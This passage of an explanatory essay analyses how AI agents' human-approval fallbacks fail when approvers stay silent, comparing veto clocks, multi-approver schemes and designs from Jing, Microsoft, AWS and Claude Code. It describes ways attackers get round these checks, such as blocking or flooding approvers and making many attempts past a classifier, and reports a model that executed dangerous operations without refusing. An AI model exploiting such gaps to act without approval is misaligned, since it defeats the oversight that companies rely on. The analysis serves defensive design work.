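An attacker who wants to stop the agent from acting can use up the budget with harmless requests, after which the agent refuses the important ones. A budget also works only if the company can add up the losses. Payments are easy to add up, but a single leaked password can do more damage than a hundred ordinary file reads, so a budget of 100 unanswered reads would do little to limit the damage.

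### A prepared safe state

Sometimes neither proceeding nor refusing is acceptable. Suppose an agent takes the online shop offline to install an update and then asks for approval to start the new version. If nobody answers and the agent proceeds, it may start software an attacker has altered. If it refuses or waits, the shop stays offline, which cost $300,000 a night in the earlier example.

The prepared safe state here would be the old version of the shop, running again. Before the update begins, someone has to keep a copy of the old version, authorise the agent to restart it without asking, and test that the restart works. Asking for approval before taking the shop offline is better still, because a refusal at that point leaves the shop running.

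For other actions, the safe state may be simpler. An agent can save an email as a draft, or keep file changes in a separate area, as YoloFS does. For an unpaid invoice, leaving the money in the account is already a safe state.

The agent must be able to reach the safe state while the attacker is interfering. Preparing an old version to fall back on doesn't help if restarting it requires a download over a connection the attacker has cut. The state must also stay safe for as long as the silence might last. Microsoft Defender's isolation is time-limited, so it may end too soon.

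An attacker may also want the agent to enter the safe state. If the update fixed a security flaw, the attacker can bring the flaw back just by keeping the approver from answering, because the agent then restores the old version. As with automatic containment, the designer has to consider what an attacker could do by triggering the safe state every night.

### Clocks that stop while the approver is out of reach

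To keep an attacker from silencing the approver until the veto window expires, a company could count down the window only while the approver's device confirms that it is receiving messages.

Suppose the finance manager has a 24-hour window to object to the $18,000 transfer, starting at 6 p.m. on Friday. An attacker blocks her phone from 7 p.m. on Friday to 7 p.m. on Sunday. An ordinary window closes at 6 p.m. on Saturday, while the phone is still blocked. If the clock instead stops while the phone is blocked, only one hour has passed when the blocking ends, so the window stays open until 6 p.m. on Monday and she has the whole working day to object.

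The result is worse without any blocking, because the approver's phone lies on the kitchen table all weekend confirming receipt, and the window closes on Saturday evening with the notice unread. Flooding can also defeat this clock, because a phone that receives 300 notices can confirm all of them.

The company could count only working hours. If the manager works from nine to five, the clock for a 24-hour window that opens on Friday evening starts on Monday morning and runs out at 5 p.m. on Wednesday. The supplier waits longer, but an attacker can't let the window run out over a weekend. The clock must also stop for holidays and leave, so the roster has to be accurate and hard for an attacker to change.

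A stricter rule would start the veto window only when the manager opens the notice. The window could then no longer expire on an unread notice, such as one sent over a weekend, but with the notice open, she could approve the payment with one more tap. The more evidence of attention the rule requires, the more the veto window resembles an ordinary approval request, and the less reason the company has to treat her silence as consent.

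The confirmations also need protection. If an attacker can send them from another device, the clock keeps running while the manager's phone is cut off. Each confirmation should carry a code that another device couldn't produce, as with alarm transmitters. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the phone itself.

A veto works only if the notice reaches the approver and the objection reaches the agent. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, covers orders that tell a running agent to stop or restrict what it does. The draft treats sending, receiving and carrying out an order as separate steps because an order can fail at any of them. The invoice agent's clock should therefore run only while messages get through in both directions, and the agent's system should check for a waiting objection before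 paying.

Someone who wants to prevent the payment can stop this clock for as long as they can block the manager's phone, so the clock needs a limit on total time out of contact, like the one borrowed from BoLD's delay buffer. At that limit, the agent should abandon the payment, and the system should alert another person who can find out why the manager's phone is unreachable.

### Several approvers

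Asking more people makes it less likely that nobody answers, but it can also make it more likely that someone approves a harmful request. Suppose a company has three approvers who act independently, each with a 10% chance of not answering and a 5% chance of carelessly approving a harmful request.

If one yes is enough, silence prevents an approval only when all three are silent, with a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%. But the harmful request goes through if any of the three is careless, with a probability of 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If the company requires two approvals, silence prevents them when at least two people are silent, and the harmful request needs at least two careless answers:

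silence: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

careless approval: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

| Approvals required | Too many people are silent | Harmful request goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One approver's | 10% | 5% |
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring approval from two of three people is better on both counts than relying on a single approver. But all three have to read each request, which leaves less attention for an attacker to exhaust by flooding.

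If a company requires k approvals from n people, an attacker has to deceive k of them to get a request approved, or silence n − k + 1 of them to prevent approval. Both numbers are two when the company requires two approvals from three people, and three when it requires three from five.

If the fallback is refusal, silencing one approver makes theft harder. When two of three approvers must agree, the remaining two must then both be careless, which has a probability of 0.25%. If the fallback is to proceed, silencing one approver gives the thief a 19% chance that too few of the others answer, and silencing two guarantees the payment unless the remaining approver's refusal stops it. The software should therefore treat an explicit no as final, whatever the others do.

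The 5% figure for carelessness is probably optimistic. At the 24% that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, a harmful request would get through 56% of the time if one approval were enough and 14.5% if two were required. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. Users may have more reasons to reject a plan, so the difference doesn't measure how carefully they read, but it suggests that a company could get more useful answers by asking about the whole job before the approver leaves than by asking about each step afterwards.

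### When approvers fail together

These figures assume that the approvers fall silent independently of one another. But the three may use the same chat service, so a single outage would silence them all. They may also have the same public holidays.

Suppose three approvers each miss 10% of requests. A shared cause silences all three 5% of the time, and their other absences are independent. If one yes is enough, silence prevents an approval 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all absences were independent. If the company requires two, the figure rises from 2.8% to 5.8%. Measuring each approver separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10% of requests.

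An attacker can pick a time when all three approvers are likely to be unavailable for the same reason. On a holiday they all observe, the chance that nobody answers may be close to 100%. Adding a fourth approver from the same office would help little, but adding one in another country who gets requests through a different service would help much more.

Carelessness can have a shared cause too. If all three approvers read the same misleading explanation from a compromised agent, they may make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always err together, requiring two approvals leaves the risk at 5% instead of reducing it to 0.7%. Showing each approver the original invoice and hiding the others' answers until everyone has decided would make their judgements more independent.

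Passing an unanswered request to a deputy, as AWS recommends, gives an attacker another opportunity. Suppose the manager answers 90% of requests and wrongly approves 5% of the harmful ones she answers, while her deputy always answers but wrongly approves 30% of the harmful ones. If the manager misses requests only by chance, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% of harmful requests get through. An attacker who blocks the manager sends every harmful request to the deputy and raises that to 30%. The deputy therefore needs to be at least as careful as the manager, and the system should tell the deputy why the request came to them. The system also needs a final fallback in case the deputy doesn't answer.

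### Four published designs that refuse when nobody answers

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, treats silence as rejection. A program outside the agent allows each action, denies it or refers it to a person. If nobody answers before a fixed timeout, the program denies the request and, much as Joshi proposes, doesn't record the denial as a person's decision. The agent can't change the program, its rules or its log, so an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't gain control of the fallback.

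Jing tested the design on 313 cases. Attacks disguised to get past the rules succeeded 98.3% of the time without protection and 7.7% of the time with the full system. These results don't test the rule for silence, because Jing counted every "ask" as though the agent had approved its own request. This cautious assumption gives the system no credit for a person who might not be there. The full system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), because two components disagreed about which folders the agent could change. Neither figure shows how much legitimate work a timeout would refuse.

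In a separate test, Jing instructed three language models to require approval for dangerous actions, with no outside program enforcing the rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never refused outright. Across all cases, including harmless ones, it chose to execute 67.3% of the time and to ask 32.7% of the time. The reported result that it permitted every dangerous operation counts each "ask" as execution. If unanswered requests were refused instead, the count would have been lower if the model had asked about any dangerous operations. The same model's measured safety can therefore depend on what the evaluation assumes happens when nobody answers.

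Jing also deliberately broke parts of the system, for instance by removing the rules or making the log unwritable, and found that it failed closed in 87.5% of these cases. A company that chooses refusal as its fallback should run similar tests, because some faults may not lead to a refusal.

According to *Tutorial 38*, Microsoft's toolkit also denies an action that requires approval if the developer hasn't set up a way to ask anyone, if the approval software produces an error, or if nobody answers within the time limit, which is five minutes by default.

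With a five-minute timeout, an attacker has to silence the approver for only five minutes, but gains little by doing so if the default is refusal. The greater problem is that the timeout also expires when approvers are in a meeting. If 30% of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example went unanswered within five minutes, refusing them would cost $15,000 a month, and the company might be tempted to change the default.

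Microsoft's *Chapter 5*, a lesson on approval, describes a toolkit setting that allows an action after a timeout. Microsoft says this is appropriate only for less critical actions, and that such cases are rare because an unimportant action wouldn't need approval in the first place. That reasoning holds for payments but not for protective steps.

Microsoft offers no such setting for errors in the software that evaluates its rules, and the toolkit denies the action whenever one occurs. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a record of a design decision from April, explains that an attacker who could trigger errors would otherwise get past every control. Microsoft accepts that mistakes in a company's rules will block legitimate actions, because staff will notice and fix those mistakes, while a mistake that lets actions through may stay hidden. The same argument applies to timeouts, since an attacker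 can trigger those too.

Refusing by default also protects only the actions for which the toolkit requires approval. The sample rules in both lessons allow any action they don't mention, so a payment tool the developer forgot to list runs without an approval request. The toolkit can also require approval from several people. In an example from Microsoft, an agent needs two approvals within 30 minutes before it deletes data or changes a live system.

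AWS leaves more of the choice to the developer. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three groups by their impact and how easily people can reverse them. The agent takes low-risk actions by itself, takes medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and needs approval for the rest. If approval doesn't come, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a "safe default", which elsewhere in AWS's guidance typically means refusal.

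In the middle group, an attacker doesn't have to silence anyone for the action to happen. But blocking the notice can hide the action, as the disabled printer did at Bangladesh Bank. A company that puts an action in this group because people can reverse it should check that they would find out in time.

AWS also recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting for review. Flooding would raise this number, and so would blocking if enough requests arrived in the meantime, but a single request timed for a Friday evening would hardly change it. For some workflows, AWS also offers a heartbeat limit, which ends the wait early if the approval application stops sending heartbeats. This makes the application a supervised channel, but it doesn't cover the manager's phone. With Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS leaves timeouts and escalation entirely to the developer's application.

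In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model reviews most of the actions that the user would otherwise be asked to approve. Anthropic calls this model the classifier, and it can review actions at any hour. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a script started the agent and no one can be asked, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic's manual of late November 2026.

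This refuses each action but doesn't limit the number of attempts. Suppose the classifier missed 1% of harmful actions, independently each time. If planted text misled an agent into making 100 attempts, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. In practice, similar attempts would probably fail together, so the risk might be lower. A developer worried about this could stop the run after a few refusals, but would also lose the legitimate work.

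An attacker gains little by cutting the agent off from the classifier. If Anthropic's server is reviewing the agent's actions, Claude Code denies any action that gets no verdict, for example because the check timed out. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's current turn.

Reading files is an exception. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent wants to read a file outside its working folders. In an unattended run, it lets the agent read the file without asking, unless the owner has turned on a setting that blocks such reads. This doesn't by itself cause a leak, because the classifier is supposed to stop the agent from sending sensitive data elsewhere, but it does remove one safeguard.

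Users can also tell the agent in conversation to wait for their review, for instance before it releases new software. The classifier then blocks the release until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the agent could go ahead without the review if Claude Code drops the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the action. The rule stays in force however long they are away.
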